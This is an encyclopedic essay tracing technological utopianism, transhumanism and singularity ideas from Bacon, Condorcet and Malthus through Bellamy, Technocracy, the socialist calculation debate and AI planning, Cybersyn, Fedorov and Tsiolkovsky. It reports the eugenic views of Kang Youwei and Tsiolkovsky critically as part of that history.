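# The history of technological utopianism, transhumanism and singularity thought

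## What the terms mean and which hopes came before 1800

Technological utopianism is the belief that technology can bring about a society free of the main evils of human life, such as poverty and disease. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs can no longer continue, or be predicted, as before. "Transhumanism" and "singularity" took on these senses only in the twentieth century, but the hopes are older. By 1800 Francis Bacon had imagined a college that would learn to do everything nature permits, and the Marquis de Condorcet had argued that human life would lengthen with no limit that anyone could specify. Thomas Robert Malthus had also written a reply to Condorcet that is still relevant to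 such arguments.

### How the three ideas relate

In 1977 the philosopher Bernard Gendron set out the reasoning of modern technological utopians in four steps: society is going through a technological revolution, the resulting growth will last, lasting growth will end economic scarcity, and the end of scarcity will remove every major social evil. This reasoning does not require people themselves to change, so they could remain mortal.

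Transhumanists want to change the people too, but they disagree about how. Some hope to merge with computers or move their consciousness onto silicon, while others expect a wholly biological future in which people rewrite their own genes, according to the entry on transhumanism at Critical Posthumanism, an online reference site. The singularity, by contrast, is a prediction, and a person can expect it with dread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, distinguishes a broad version, in which accelerating change leads to some kind of discontinuity, from the narrower one now in common use, in which self-improving artificial intelligence brings radical change within a very short time. He adds that transhumanists disagree about whether such sudden change is likely. The most hopeful writers combine all three ideas, expecting that machines cleverer than people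 will soon arrive and end both ageing and material want. But for most of this history, somebody has held one of these ideas while rejecting or ignoring the others.

### Three religious patterns

Critics often compare these movements with eschatology, the older religious doctrines about the end of history, judgement and salvation. Christopher Coenen, for example, describes transhumanism as an expression of "displaced eschatological needs".

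Millenarianism takes its name from the Latin for a thousand. In the twentieth chapter of the Book of Revelation, an angel chains Satan for a thousand years, during which the martyrs return to life and reign with Christ. This reign is followed by a last battle, the judgement of the dead, and a new heaven and earth in which nobody dies. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, took the thousand years to mean the existing age of the Church, which left believers no earthly kingdom to wait for, and most Western theologians followed him. But movements that read the passage literally kept appearing. The historian Norman Cohn, in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), described the salvation they looked for as collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. A movement that trusts in engineering can share the first four of these traits, but it differs greatly in not relying on a miracle.

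Joachim of Fiore, a Calabrian abbot who died in 1202, expected the improvement to happen within history. He divided time into three ages, matching the Trinity. In the age of the Father, which ran through the Old Testament, people lived under the law. The age of the Son began with the New Testament and belonged to the clergy. In the coming age of the Spirit, contemplatives would understand scripture directly, in freedom and peace. The ages overlap, each beginning within the one before. Joachim counted forty-two generations on either side of Christ's birth, and some of his followers, allowing thirty years to a generation, expected the great change in 1260. It did not come, but people kept Joachim's idea that history has a direction, passes through stages and reaches its best stage on earth, before the Last Judgement.

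The Gnostics hoped to escape the material world. Historians use the name for a number of groups active from about the second century, and dispute whether they formed a single movement. In many of their texts, a lesser and ignorant god made the material world, and a spark of the true God is trapped in the human body. A person frees the spark through *gnosis*, or knowledge, which here means recognizing where the spark came from. After death it returns to its source. Gnostics of this kind expected to be rid of the body, whereas orthodox Christians expected God to raise it. The Gnostic hope resembles the hope of moving a mind onto a computer, but gnosis did not involve studying nature, which a Gnostic had little reason to value.

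### Bacon's college of research

Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, valued it above nearly everything, and he linked his programme to biblical prophecy. The title page of his *Novum Organum* (1620), which set out a new method for science, carries a verse from the Book of Daniel foretelling that in the last days many will travel and knowledge will grow.

Francis Bacon's utopia, *The New Atlantis*, tells of a ship that sails from Peru for China and Japan but is driven by winds to an unknown island called Bensalem. Bacon seems to have written it about 1623, after his political fall, and his literary executor William Rawley published it in 1627, the year after Bacon's death. The islanders are Christians who know most of the habitable world but keep themselves hidden from it. Their main institution is Salomon's House, a college for the study of nature. The island converted about twenty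 years after Christ's ascension, when a pillar of light topped by a cross appeared off the coast and a member of the college judged it a true miracle.

One of the Fathers of the house tells the narrator that its purpose is to learn the hidden causes of things and to enlarge "the bounds of human empire, to the effecting of all things possible". Thirty-six fellows divide the labour. Twelve, the Merchants of Light, sail abroad under the names of other nations and bring back books and patterns of experiments. Three fellows hold each of the other posts. Depredators collect the experiments they find in books, Mystery-men collect those of craftsmen, and Pioneers try new ones of their own. Compilers arrange the results in tables, and Dowry-men search the experiments for anything useful to human life. All the fellows then meet to confer. After that, the Lamps design experiments that reach deeper into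 nature, the Inoculators carry them out, and the Interpreters of Nature turn the findings into general principles.

How the fellows organize their work matters more than any single marvel in Bacon's story. No fellow has to excel at everything, and the results of each round of work determine the next experiments. Bacon describes an organization that would find out whether the marvels are attainable, but he doesn't prove that they are.

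Many of the powers he lists concern living bodies. The fellows use deep caves to cure some diseases and to prolong the lives of hermits who choose to stay there. They prepare a "Water of Paradise" for health and long life, and adjust the air in Chambers of Health. They try poisons, medicines and surgery on beasts and birds to learn "what may be wrought upon the body of man". They keep animals alive after removing parts that Europeans think vital, revive some that seem dead, make others larger or smaller, and cross different kinds to produce new, fertile ones. They produce worms, flies and fishes from rotting matter and know beforehand which creature will result. They also have engines more powerful than the greatest cannon, boats that go under water and "some degrees of flying in the air". Rawley printed the story with a list of works that Bacon wished to see, which begins with prolonging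 life, restoring youth to some degree and slowing ageing.

Bacon wrote much less about society. Rawley's preface to Bacon's fable presents the college as a model for interpreting nature "for the benefit of man". The Francis Bacon Research Trust's *Francis Bacon's New Atlantis* (2020) reproduces Rawley's report that Bacon also meant to compose "a frame of Laws" for the best commonwealth. Bacon turned to collecting his natural history instead and never wrote the laws. Without them, nobody in the story seems able to overrule the college's fellows, who decide among themselves which inventions to publish, swear an oath to conceal the others, and reveal only some of their secrets to the state.

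Critical Posthumanism records that Max More, a founder of the modern transhumanist movement, proposed a new calendar whose year zero would be the publication of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*. The choice has some basis, because Bacon wrote about longer life, the remaking of living things, and the organized research needed to achieve both. But the researchers he imagined sing hymns to God every day, and he did not promise an escape from death or set a date for anything.

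### Condorcet and Godwin on a life without fixed term

By the mid-eighteenth century, some writers regarded the human body as a machine. Bostrom cites the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, whose *L'Homme Machine* described man as a collection of springs that wind each other up. Bostrom reasons that if people consist of matter that obeys the same physics as everything else, they should in principle be able to learn to alter themselves as they alter other objects.

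Condorcet, a mathematician and a politician of the French Revolution, drew a more sweeping conclusion. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the revolutionary government and died in custody in 1794, before it was published. His argument has two stages. In the first, he held that people can go on improving indefinitely even with their present faculties, because knowledge accumulates and better institutions spread its benefits. Thomas Robert Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), describes one institution Condorcet proposed, a common fund, calculated from mortality and interest rates, that would support the old, widows and orphans and give the young the capital to start a family.

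Condorcet also asked how much more people might hope for if their faculties and bodies could improve. He thought people would live longer with better medicine, food and housing, moderate exercise, the end of both misery and great wealth, and the gradual removal of contagious disease. Eventually they would die only from extraordinary accidents or from their bodies wearing out, which would happen later and later. "No doubt man will not become immortal," he wrote, in the translation that Bostrom prints, but the span between birth and natural death would be "indefinite", with no limit that anyone could specify.

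Condorcet gave the word "indefinite" two mathematical meanings. In the first, the average life span keeps growing but never passes some ceiling. If it gained ten years in one century, five in the next, two and a half in the one after, and so on, it would lengthen for ever, but the total gain would never reach twenty years. Condorcet was willing to call such a life span indefinite, at least in relation to us, as long as nobody could say where the ceiling lay. In the second meaning, the average life span eventually exceeds any number anyone names. He did not claim to know which of these two patterns human life would follow.

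William Godwin, the English political philosopher, went further in *Political Justice* (1793). He blamed nearly all vice and misery on government and property, and expected a society of equals in which half an hour's work a day would meet everyone's needs. He answered the worry that such a society would overpopulate the earth by saying that three quarters of the habitable globe lay uncultivated and that the problem was "myriads of centuries" away. He also suggested, in what he labelled a conjecture, that the passion between the sexes might die out and that the mind might gain such command over the body that people would cease to die. He argued from everyday experience that good news can dispel an illness, and that a man who walks twenty miles with an absorbing purpose arrives fresh while an indolent walker arrives exhausted. Godwin belongs to the history of transhumanism almost entirely for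 his goal, because his conjecture relied on neither medicine nor machinery.

### Malthus's reply

Malthus, an English clergyman who first published his essay anonymously, answered both men with two independent arguments. The better known one concerns food. He argued, on the evidence of the United States, that population doubles every twenty-five years when nothing checks it. Food production, even on generous assumptions, grows in each such period only by the amount the country produces today. Suppose Britain starts with seven million people and enough food for all of them. After *n* periods it has 7 × 2ⁿ million people and food for 7 × (*n* + 1) million. After a century, when *n* is 4, it has 112 million people and food for 35 million.

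Malthus argued that since people cannot live without food, misery and vice must keep population within the food supply. He thought Godwin's happy society would destroy itself within about thirty years because it would remove every obstacle to early marriage. Condorcet had seen that population might one day outgrow the food supply but thought that day was extremely distant. Malthus replied that the pressure had existed throughout recorded history.

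Malthus's forecast failed. Britain now has more than sixty million people, who eat better than his contemporaries did. Farming and trade supplied far more food than he allowed for, and couples learned to limit births. Condorcet had hinted at this remedy, but Malthus thought it would destroy the virtue that reformers wanted.

Malthus's argument about the length of life has held up much better. He held that anyone who predicts a change in human nature should first show that it has begun. If a writer told him that man would eventually become an ostrich, he could not strictly refute it, but the writer ought to show that necks were getting longer and hair was turning into stubs of feathers before expecting anyone to agree. Condorcet had very little evidence of this kind. Climate, food and habits make lives longer or shorter, but Malthus could find no sign in recorded history that the natural span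 was increasing.

The remaining argument, as Malthus read it, was that human life has no limit because nobody can say exactly where the limit is. He countered with the example of Leicestershire sheep, which breeders wanted to have small heads and small legs. The breeders had a maxim that you may breed to any degree of nicety you please, because some of the offspring will always have the desired quality in a greater degree than their parents. If that were always true, repeated breeding would shrink the heads and legs until they vanished. That is absurd, so there must be a limit, even though no breeder can point to it. Malthus could still say that the heads and legs would never be as small as a rat's, even if the breeding went on for ever. Similarly, nobody can claim to have seen the largest possible carnation, but anybody can safely say that no carnation will grow to the size of a large cabbage.

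Progress whose limit is "merely undefined" is not unlimited, because a limit can exist even if we don't know what it is. This is easy to overlook when extending a rising trend, and Malthus also gave an example from technology. He supposed that the first people to improve the telescope expected its powers to increase as long as they could make it bigger, until experience taught them that a very large telescope has a small field of view, lacks light and magnifies disturbances in the air.

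Malthus's argument damages Condorcet's position less than Malthus thought, because a life span that approaches an unknown ceiling is one of the two things Condorcet meant by "indefinite". It does defeat anyone who expects life to pass every bound merely because no bound is in sight. But it doesn't show that the limit is near. Malthus could name a size that the sheep would never reach, but for human beings he named no age and relied on the fact that everyone so far had died. Later evidence gives both men some support. Life expectancy at birth in England has roughly doubled since Malthus wrote, which Condorcet would have counted in his own favour. However, most of the gain came from preventing early deaths, and the longest life on reliable record, that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997, ended at 122.

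Malthus accepted that human beings could improve to some degree, and thought that attention to breeding might well increase size, strength, beauty and "perhaps even longevity". He doubted that the practice would ever become general, because it would mean "condemning all the bad specimens to celibacy". The eugenicists of the twentieth century did not think this obstacle was insurmountable.

Malthus answered Godwin's case for the power of the mind with everyday examples, arguing that a strong motive distracts people from fatigue and pain but does not change the body. If a man who has already walked twenty miles is given double the motive to walk another twenty, and then four times the motive to set out a third time, the distance he covers will still depend on his muscles. Malthus also had a bad toothache as he wrote. He was absorbed enough in writing to forget it for a moment or two, but the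 tooth was no better afterward.

He also thought the conjecture arose because both men had rejected revealed religion, and with it the promise of eternal life, but could not bring themselves to leave immortality out of their systems. Their version struck him as unjust, because all the great and virtuous people of the past would stay dead and only those alive at the right time would benefit. He considered the resurrection of a spiritual body "indefinitely more probable" than the immortality of man on earth, since resurrection contradicts nothing that anyone has observed.

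## Societies planned by engineers

Francis Bacon never wrote the laws of his island, so he did not specify who should govern a country with a research college. Henri de Saint-Simon, a French count who had fought in the American Revolution and speculated in land, thought scientists and manufacturers should govern. In 1819 he asked his readers to suppose that France lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and producers overnight. He thought the country would need a generation to recover. He then asked them to suppose that it had lost thirty thousand other people, including the royal family, the ministers, the bishops and the richest landowners. He said the French would be sorry, because they were a kind people, but the country would keep working. The authorities prosecuted him for this argument, and a jury acquitted him.

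According to New World Encyclopedia's *Saint Simon*, Saint-Simon wanted industrial chiefs to control society and men of science to give the spiritual direction that the medieval Church had given. He saw no deep conflict between factory owners and their workers, since both produced useful things. Friedrich Engels later credited him with the idea that governing people would give way to administering things. Brick (2011) notes in *The Proffered Pen* that historians have long recognized the Saint-Simonian movement's influence on nineteenth-century engineers. Some of Saint-Simon's followers promoted railways, investment banks and a canal at Suez.

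Saint-Simon had a good case that France needed its engineers more than its dukes, but that doesn't mean engineers should decide what the country builds. An engineer can work out how to build a bridge or a hospital, but engineering can't determine which to build if there is steel for only one. Everyone who later planned a society along these lines had to find some way to make such choices.

### Bellamy's industrial army and its critics

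In 1888 the American journalist Edward Bellamy published *Looking Backward*, a novel about such a society. It became one of the best-selling American books of the century. In the novel, a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. By then, private companies have merged into one, and the nation has taken it over without violence.

All citizens serve in an "industrial army" from the age of twenty-one to forty-five. For the first three years they do whatever common labour their officers assign. Then they choose a trade. To match volunteers to jobs, the administration shortens the working day in trades that attract too few people, such as mining, and lengthens it in those that attract too many.

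Each year the nation credits every citizen with an equal share of what it produces and issues a pasteboard "credit card" for the amount. A clerk in the public store punches out the price of each purchase. Citizens cannot transfer credit to one another, and unspent credit normally returns to the common stock. Pay does not depend on output, because Bellamy thought that all who do their best deserve the same. The sick, the blind and the disabled do light tasks in an "invalid corps" and draw the same credit as everyone else. A healthy person who persistently refuses to work is kept in solitary confinement on bread and water until he gives in.

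In Bellamy's plan, people retire at forty-five on full credit, and he regarded retirement as the best part of life. Only the retired elect the president, because Bellamy feared that letting workers choose their own commanders would ruin discipline. People still in service therefore cannot vote for the head of the organization that employs them, feeds them and can imprison them. Readers founded more than a hundred clubs to promote the plan.

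William Morris, the English designer and socialist, reviewed Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* in 1889 and disliked nearly all of it. Bellamy had treated work as a burden, to be relieved by more machinery and early retirement on a pension. Morris thought people would work willingly if they enjoyed the work itself. In *News from Nowhere* (1890) he described a future England without money, prisons or government, where people store manure in the Houses of Parliament and use machines only for work they would hate to do by hand. He mostly avoids the problem of planning by having people want less and make things close to home, and he doesn't explain who would build the machines.

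E. M. Forster worried about dependence on machines. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Each technician understands only one part of it, so when the apparatus that repairs the rest begins to fail, nobody can mend it and the civilization dies.

Kang Youwei, a Chinese scholar and reformer, worked on a utopia in the same decades, though his *Datong shu* (Book of the Great Unity) appeared in full only in 1935, after his death. He traced suffering to the boundaries between nations, classes, races, sexes and families. In his utopia, a world government would own land and industry, public nurseries would bring up children, renewable contracts would replace marriage, and machines would cut the working day to a few hours. Like Joachim of Fiore, he divided history into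 three ages, but he took them from a Confucian tradition. His plan for universal harmony also depended on eugenics, the attempt to improve the inherited traits of a population. He expected to end the boundary between races by making dark-skinned peoples disappear through intermarriage, resettlement and, in some cases, sterilization.

### Technocracy and the energy certificate

The American economist Thorstein Veblen made an economic argument for putting engineers in charge. *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) argues that owners profit by holding output below what their plants could produce, because scarcity keeps prices high. Veblen called this sabotage. Engineers had no such motive, so he suggested, perhaps half seriously, that a "soviet of technicians" could run industry at full capacity.

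Howard Scott, who had gathered a small group of technical men in New York after the First World War, wanted to measure that capacity. In 1932 Columbia University gave him space for an Energy Survey of North America. His staff charted how much energy and labour each industry had used per unit of output over the past century. Scott concluded from the charts that machines were replacing workers faster than a system based on prices could create new jobs for them. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed that winter, and newspapers wrote about Technocracy almost daily.

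Scott and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert proposed to replace money with energy certificates. They reasoned that the value of a dollar changes from year to year while a unit of energy stays the same. If a community of 100 people could use 1,200,000 kilowatt-hours in the coming period, the engineers would set aside 400,000 to maintain the plant and run free services such as schools and hospitals. They would divide the remaining 800,000 equally, and each person would receive certificates for 8,000 in his or her own name.

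Making and delivering a coat takes 60 kilowatt-hours, so that is its price. A woman who buys one hands over certificates for 60 and has 7,940 left. The shop can't spend the certificates. The clerk cancels them and records what she bought, where and when. If forty people buy coats that week, the engineers see 2,400 kilowatt-hours cancelled and forty coats to replace. At the end of the period the remaining certificates expire, and the engineers issue new ones against the next energy budget. Nobody can save, lend or inherit them.

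This works as bookkeeping, but the certificate counts only energy, and other things are scarce too. Suppose the shop has ten coats of a rare wool that also take 60 kilowatt-hours each, and fifty people want one. The price cannot rise, because it only records the energy used, so the shop has to use a queue or a lottery, or an official has to choose who gets a coat. The price also doesn't show whether a tailor spent a week or an hour on the coat.

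The movement broke up in January 1933. Reporters discovered that Scott lacked the engineering credentials he claimed, and other engineers challenged his figures. He gave a rambling speech on national radio, Columbia broke with him, and his colleagues split into rival groups. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal soon offered the unemployed relief and jobs without abolishing money or elections. The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), blamed the failure on the lack of a workable political theory. The technocrats expected the price system to collapse by itself and had no plan for gaining power if it didn't. Scott's own organization, Technocracy Inc., lasted for decades but never came close to governing.

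### The argument about prices

The Viennese economist Ludwig von Mises had published the main objection to all such schemes in 1920. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the dispute to his colleague Otto Neurath, who argued that the First World War had proved central planning feasible and that money would become unnecessary.

A railway that can go through a mountain or round it illustrates Mises's reasoning. The tunnel takes more skilled labour and explosives, and the detour takes more steel and land. Nobody can subtract tons of steel from hours of labour, so the planner needs a common unit. Market prices supply one, because the price of steel reflects what others would pay to use it elsewhere. But such prices form only when owners buy and sell. If the state owns all the steel, land and machines, nobody trades them, and the planner has no prices to show which route wastes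 less.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, tell managers to treat it as given, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Friedrich Hayek gave his best-known answer in 1945. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarizes it as the claim that the facts an efficient plan depends on are never available to a single mind. A shipper knows of a half-empty journey leaving this afternoon, and a shopkeeper knows what his regular customers like. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and it goes out of date before anyone could report it.

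Advocates of cybernetic planning answered that computers could do the market's work faster. In an essay published posthumously in 1967, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The economist Wassily Leontief had supplied the mathematics. Suppose that each ton of steel takes half a ton of coal to make, each ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel, and consumers need 90 tons of steel and 50 of coal. Total steel output *s* and coal output *c* must satisfy *s* = 0.1*c* + 90 and *c* = 0.5*s* + 50, so the economy must produce 100 tons of each. For a whole economy the same calculation is *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* lists the outputs, *A* lists the inputs needed per unit of each output, and *d* lists final demand.

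In 1993 Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that modern computers could solve such systems for an entire country. They were probably right about the arithmetic. But somebody has to supply the numbers in *A* and *d*, and a steelworks manager who wants an easy target has a reason to overstate how much coal he needs. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes Cockshott and Cottrell as accepting that planners would need the right incentives for accurate reporting as well as the right machines. The recipes in the equations are also fixed, so solving them can't uncover a better way to make steel.

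### OGAS and Cybersyn

In 1962 Victor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a nationwide computer network, later called OGAS, to the Soviet authorities. He wanted a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and thousands of terminals in factories and offices, all exchanging economic data over telephone lines. At first he also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments.

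The Soviet leadership never funded the whole of OGAS. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* says that the authorities balked at the cost, which it puts at over a trillion of today's dollars. That figure looks high beside Glushkov's own estimate of about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), gives more weight to rivalry within the state. Ministries guarded their own data, and in 1970 the finance minister helped to persuade the Politburo to cut the project down. Ministries and factories then built many separate computer systems, most of which could not communicate with one another. OGAS therefore never tested whether a computer can plan an economy, but it did show that officials who compete for budgets may refuse to share the information a planner needs.

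Chile built more with far less equipment. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was nationalizing industry quickly, invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help manage it. Beer's design for the project, Cybersyn, left more to the factories than FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) suggests when it describes Cybersyn as a system for coordinating the entire economy. Each factory was to send a few figures a day, such as output and absenteeism, by telex to Santiago, where a computer would check them for unusual changes and send any warning back to the factory first. The warning would go up to the industry's managers, and then to the national development agency, only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time.

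The telex network worked and the statistical software ran in an early form, but the economic simulator never became a working policy tool. Designers finished a prototype operations room, with seven swivel chairs that had buttons in the armrests, and drew many of the slides for its screens by hand.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government set up a command centre and used the telexes to learn which roads were open, which factories lacked fuel and where it still had trucks. Eden Medina reports in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that the network carried about two thousand messages a day. These helped the government keep food and fuel moving, though the strike ended in November only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The network's success is good evidence that fast communication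 helps, but little evidence on whether automated planning would work, because people wrote the messages and made the decisions. Augusto Pinochet's coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could try the full design.

### Whether AI changes the argument

The British writer Aaron Bastani revived the old hope of technological abundance in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He argued that solar power, automation, gene editing, cultured meat and asteroid mining are driving the cost of one more unit of energy, labour, medicine, food and minerals towards zero. Firms can charge for such things only by keeping them scarce, so he wanted the state to provide housing, transport, health care and education free. If he is right, planners have less to calculate, because they have little need to economize on things that cost almost nothing. But costs can keep falling without ever reaching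 zero, and some goods, such as riverside flats, would remain scarce even if solar power were cheap.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés, without assuming abundance. Let α be the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could realize on her own, and λ the factor by which her effort gains value when headquarters directs all the cafés together. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. This holds only if headquarters can learn what the managers know. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, she should own the café, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data.

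AI also lets headquarters handle more branches at once. If headquarters can handle *K* of *N* similar branches, the threshold for λ becomes (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 21 cafés and α at one half, λ must exceed 4.65 if headquarters can handle only seven, and 1.55 if it can handle them all. Software had already begun to centralize decisions in the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

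Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI may instead move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Much of a franchise's skill in marketing and supply sits at headquarters, and a café owner with good AI might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism. He seems right, because a chain that centralizes still buys its flour and ovens at market prices. The Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), though fiercely partisan, makes a similar point about Amazon, which it says can plan on a vast scale because Amazon and everyone it deals with own property and can calculate. Better access to information weakens Hayek's 1945 argument but does not answer Mises's argument about calculation.

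Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries. Across ten of these economies, the planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market. He warns, however, that his design favours the planner. Only the planner uses the table of what each industry needs from the others, and the program sets the planner's rights violations at zero. In a typical run, 41 per cent of the industries had no firms, which put the markets at a severe disadvantage. The simulation therefore does not settle whether planning works better than markets.

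Hayek's defenders rely more on his later argument that competition creates knowledge as well as transmitting it. Cosmos Institute cites the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No planner could have collected data on that demand beforehand, because the product helped create it. A planned economy could also try out new products, but it would need many people free to attempt them and a way to stop funding the failures, both of which Lange's board lacked.

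Robson and Tosi add in *AI and Political Economy* that a planning AI would have to predict other AIs that were also predicting it. They also claim that it would need to track the thoughts of everyone in the world economy, but this overstates the requirement, since supermarkets forecast the demand for bread without knowing what each customer is thinking. The AI company Thinking Machines also sided with Hayek in July 2026. It called productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" and said that a centralized intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner, in a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026).

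Some socialists have given up the search for a single unit. Aaron Benanav proposes that elected boards allocate investment by weighing ecology, free time, care and the quality of work against one another, using a public statistical system that shows the trade-offs of each choice. Under this plan, voters and their boards would choose between the bridge and the hospital, and engineers would report the consequences. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov objects that people form their values partly by using new technology, so a board cannot decide in advance what it wants from AI. He would rather fund many local experiments, such as AI models that cities or cooperatives run under their own rules. Benanav replied that he had never asked society to fix its values in advance.

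## Russian cosmism and the Soviet plan to remake man

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought that no society could be just if it left out the dead. He wanted science to bring them all back in their own bodies, whereas Bellamy and the Technocrats worked out how to share goods among the living. Later writers made Fedorov the founder of "Russian cosmism", a school whose members supposedly expected humanity to defeat death and settle the universe. Its other famous member is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the mathematics of the space rocket. Historians disagree about whether the school ever existed, and the two men had less in common than the label suggests.

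### Fedorov's Common Task

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince. He lived on very little, gave away most of his salary and published nothing. Three years after his death, two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* and gave them to interested intellectuals, according to Siddiqi's *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016). Leo Tolstoy, who had known Fedorov well, wrote in a letter that he didn't share the plan for a general resurrection but that it was "not as crazy as it sounds". The letter opens *What Was Man Created For?* (1990), an English selection of Fedorov's work.

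Fedorov's plan starts from the idea that people owe their lives to their parents and, through them, to all their ancestors. A person is "a son of all the deceased fathers and not a vagrant in the crowd", he wrote in a passage reprinted as *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*. He found what most people called progress indecent, because each generation enjoys what earlier ones built but leaves them dead. To return what they owed, the living would have to resurrect their ancestors.

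He also thought that death was the one enemy all people share, so fighting it could unite them across classes and nations. He believed no lesser reform could cure society's ills while everyone still died. As a devout Orthodox Christian, he saw resurrection as the centre of the faith, but he refused to leave it to God. Dobieszewski explains that, in Fedorov's view, treating resurrection as a mystery for prayer alone makes people passive and reconciles them to death. Russian has separate words for rising from the dead and raising the dead, and Fedorov preferred the second.

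Fedorov believed that people die because they cannot control nature, either inside their bodies or outside them. "Nature—This is our enemy," he wrote. Chepurin and Dubilet link this view to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov admired experiments of 1891 in making rain with explosives, and hoped that armies would one day fight drought instead of each other. He thought scholars had become a separate class that treated crop failure and disease as questions for specialists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he wanted the uneducated to demand that the educated serve as a temporary task force for the Kingdom of God.

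Fedorov's plan included space travel because some particles of the dead had scattered beyond the Earth and would have to be collected, and because the resurrected would need somewhere to live. He mentioned Malthus in this connection, and his plan in a way answers Malthus's concern about overpopulation. By the usual estimates more than a hundred billion people have lived, far too many for one planet, but Fedorov expected births to end along with deaths, so the number would stop growing. Resurrection also answered Malthus's complaint that earthly immortality would be unjust to good people who had died too early for it.

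The weakest part of Fedorov's plan is its method, rebuilding the dead from their original particles. The same carbon atom may have belonged to dozens of people in turn, and early Christian writers had already puzzled over which body should get such shared matter back. Fedorov could avoid the problem by accepting any carbon atom, but he would then lose one of his two reasons for going into space, which was to search for the originals. It is also unclear whether a rebuilt body would contain the person who died. The Christian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev admired Fedorov's hope of resurrection but rejected his materialist means, because he thought Fedorov had never worked out how spirit is related to nature. Siddiqi adds the political objection that everyone would be required to take part in the Common Task.

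### Tsiolkovsky's rocket and his ethics

Tsiolkovsky was a nearly deaf schoolteacher in Kaluga, a provincial town south-west of Moscow. In 1903 he published a paper showing that a liquid-fuelled rocket could leave Earth. Siddiqi calls this paper and its supplements the first fully coherent mathematical treatment of spaceflight anywhere.

A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. When it throws out one hundredth of its mass, it gains about one hundredth of the exhaust's speed. Since the rocket keeps getting lighter, each kilogram of gas adds more speed than the last. Adding up these gains gives the rocket equation, *v* = *c* ln(*M*/*m*), where *v* is the speed gained, *c* the exhaust speed, *M* the starting mass, *m* the mass left when the fuel is gone, and ln the natural logarithm.

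A rocket needs a speed of roughly 8 kilometres a second for a low orbit. If a 100-tonne rocket reaches that speed with exhaust leaving at 4 kilometres a second, ignoring gravity and air resistance, the logarithm must equal 2, so *M*/*m* is about 7.4. That leaves 13.5 tonnes for the engine, tanks and crew. With gunpowder exhaust leaving at only 1 kilometre a second, the logarithm must equal 8, so *M*/*m* is nearly 3,000 and only 34 kilograms reach orbit. Adding more gunpowder hardly helps, so Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which give a much faster exhaust.

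Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wanted humanity to leave the Earth first of all to survive, because he feared overpopulation, asteroids and the eventual death of the sun. He also wanted to change the species. From 1914 he set out a "cosmic philosophy" in booklets that he paid for himself, and he eventually wrote far more philosophy than technical work.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky believed that every atom is alive and can feel to some degree. In a stone, he thought, an atom sleeps without any sense of time, and in an animal or a person it shares that creature's happiness or pain. It doesn't notice the intervals between these lives, so they seem like one continuous life, and death is an illusion. He concluded that a rational egoist should want no creature anywhere to suffer, because the atoms in a person's body will later belong to other creatures.

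Tsiolkovsky wanted to end suffering by getting rid of the creatures that suffer. Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, writes that Tsiolkovsky wanted to eliminate all animals, most plants, and people he judged physically or morally defective. Tsiolkovsky compared this to a gardener's weeding. In a piece finished in 1918, he wrote that the good of every atom required "the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity". He expected the best people to reproduce artificially, spread over the planets and finally turn into a kind of immortal radiation.

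Tsiolkovsky's ethic rests on the claim that atoms feel, for which he had no evidence. Even if he were right, that would be a reason to relieve suffering, not to remove the sufferers. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, who read Tsiolkovsky's booklets eagerly, objected that the survival of matter does nothing for people who want to survive as themselves. Fedorov, who wanted to bring back every dead person, including the sick and the obscure, when Tsiolkovsky was ready to discard most of the living, would surely have agreed with Zabolotsky.

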